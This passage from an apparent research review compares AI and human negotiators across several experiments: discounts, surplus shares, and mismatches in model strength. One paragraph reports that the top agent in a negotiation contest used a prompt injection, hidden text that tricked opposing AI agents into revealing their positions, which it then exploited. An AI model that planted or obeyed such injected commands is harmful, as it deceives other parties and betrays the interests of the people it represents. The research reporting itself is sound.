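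### Who came out ahead

In *Haggling with a Bot* (Chen and Huang, 2026), people played retailers who negotiated a wholesale price and quantity with LLM suppliers. According to Fu and colleagues, the results mostly resembled those of negotiations between people. But when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers, the LLMs obtained higher prices and a larger share of the surplus.

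Either condition could have helped the LLMs. A retailer who may be left with unsold stock has more to calculate, and one who can't talk has no way to plead or complain. But Liang and Xu note that the LLMs needed explicit guidance about their minimum profit to bargain stably.

Herold, Heller and colleagues (2025) reversed the roles in *Brave new procurement deals*, where people sold to a chatbot based on ChatGPT in three experiments. Business students took part in two of them and professional negotiators in the third. Some participants faced a competitive chatbot and others a collaborative one.

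The competitive chatbot won larger discounts and better payment terms. It also finished sooner, so it didn't win by outlasting people. The sellers responded with more insistent and intimidating language, but still conceded more. They trusted the collaborative chatbot more, were happier with its deals and were keener to deal with it again. A firm that uses the competitive chatbot with the same suppliers every year could therefore lose some of its discount later.

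These results qualify the evidence from Project Deal that telling an AI to be tough achieves little. In that market the other side was also an AI, and the owners' requests were only part of each agent's instructions. But Herold and colleagues compared two chatbots, so their experiments don't show that either would outperform a human buyer.

Herold and colleagues also varied whether the item was easy to replace or a bottleneck that few others could supply. A supplier of a bottleneck item should have a stronger position, because the buyer has poor alternatives. They found no significant evidence that this mattered. People playing a supplier for an hour may not use such an advantage as fully as a real supplier would.

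An AI may also gain from seeming well informed. Shen and Jin (2024) found that people in imagined shopping negotiations adjusted their counter-offers less when an algorithm made the offer, because they thought its price was more accurate. According to Fu and colleagues, the effect was especially strong among people from poorer backgrounds. The van's buyer might therefore challenge a price of 5,800 from the owner but accept it from her AI, even if the owner chose the figure.

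#### People, LLMs and a calculating program

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 216 people with LLMs and with programs written for the task. Players in groups of three traded coloured chips. Everyone valued a green chip at $0.50, but each player had private values between $0.10 and $1 for the other colours. If one player valued blue chips at $0.20 and another at $0.90, both could gain by trading blue for green.

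The programs, called Bayesian agents, kept a running estimate of the other players' values. They ruled out any values that didn't fit the trades those players had accepted or refused, and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for themselves.

In the version with three colours, people captured 59% of the possible gains and the better LLM, GPT-4o, captured 62%. Across all versions, the Bayesian agents captured between 74% and 80%. They made selfish proposals that the others often refused. People's proposals looked fairer, while GPT-4o made generous ones that other copies of it usually accepted.

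The researchers never mixed the groups, so these percentages measure how little each group wasted, not how well one kind of player would do against another. GPT-4o's generosity suggests that a person could have done well against it. The Bayesian agents' success suggests that a selfish machine can bargain without wasting much, but the other players in their groups refused only trades that would lose them money. The same strategy would have been less profitable against people who refuse trades out of resentment.

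### When a stronger agent meets a weaker one

Contests between AI agents show how much a weaker bargainer can lose. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had LLMs negotiate the prices of real cars, electronics and homes. Both agents had access to the retail price, and the seller's agent also had access to the wholesale cost. The table compares the strong model DeepSeek-R1 with two weaker ones.

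| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from retail | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

Weak sellers lost more than weak buyers. Even when selling to a copy of itself, DeepSeek-R1 gave a discount of only about 6%, so a weak buyer had little discount to lose, while a weak seller could give away the whole margin between retail and wholesale.

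The 14% is the fall in what the buyer paid, although Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes it as lost profit. The seller's profit would fall by a larger percentage. If the goods cost the seller 70% of the original price, a 14% price cut would take away almost half the profit.

In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 contestants wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations. All the agents ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so only their instructions differed. The agent that claimed the most value used a prompt injection, a hidden command that tricked opposing agents into revealing their positions. It then pressed them whenever they offered less than they had revealed.

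A command aimed at software doesn't work on a person, so this advantage wouldn't carry over to a human opponent. But a person could use the same trick against an AI. The contest also included 1,550 negotiations between agents and 259 people, which was not yet enough for Vaccaro and colleagues to rank the agents reliably.

Project Deal gives the clearest evidence that people may not notice a loss. Anthropic gave some employees agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and others agents based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus agents earned $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers than Haiku agents. The average price was about $20. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

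Yet employees rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one run of the market and the other model in another, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Their agents settled without consulting them, so they had no chance to refuse. But people who see nothing wrong with a poor deal would be unlikely to refuse it anyway, because they can't resent a loss they don't recognise.

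These results seem to conflict with those of Liang and Xu, who found that the more capable model doesn't always get the larger share when the models come from different companies. But Project Deal compared two models from one company, and the capability gap between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-3.5 was very wide. A large difference in capability probably helps, but between strong models from different companies, a tendency to concede can matter more.

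### Old models, short games and small stakes

Companies have since replaced most of the models in these experiments. Qian and colleagues used models from May 2024, and Vaccaro and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, which is about as old. Zhu and colleagues tested models available by early 2025, including the much older GPT-3.5. Project Deal took place in December 2025, and the Osaka experiment in March 2026. Newer models may be harder to trick and less generous. People's reactions to machines probably change more slowly, but people may refuse more often if a machine offers them less.

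The stakes were also small. In Osaka, each point was worth 40 yen and only one game in ten counted toward payment, so a student who refused 40 points gave up at most 160 yen on average, or about a dollar. People seem to offer and accept roughly similar shares when they bargain with each other for larger sums, but none of these experiments tested whether they would refuse a machine's offer when several months' pay was at stake.

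None of them tested a long negotiation either. About 88% of the games in Osaka ended in the first round. Each extra round reduced the value of the points but took the students almost no time, and the AI's points lost value under the same rules as theirs. The games therefore gave the AI no benefit from its main advantage over a person, which is that it gives up almost nothing by bargaining for another round.

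The AI also had no instructions to exploit delay. Researchers could test the effect of such instructions by having people bargain for real money over several evenings against an AI that replies at once and is told to hold out. Many people will give way if they behave like the high-cost players in the 30-shekel experiment, but they may walk out if they resent the tactic, as some of Weg and Zwick's players did when the rules let them quit.
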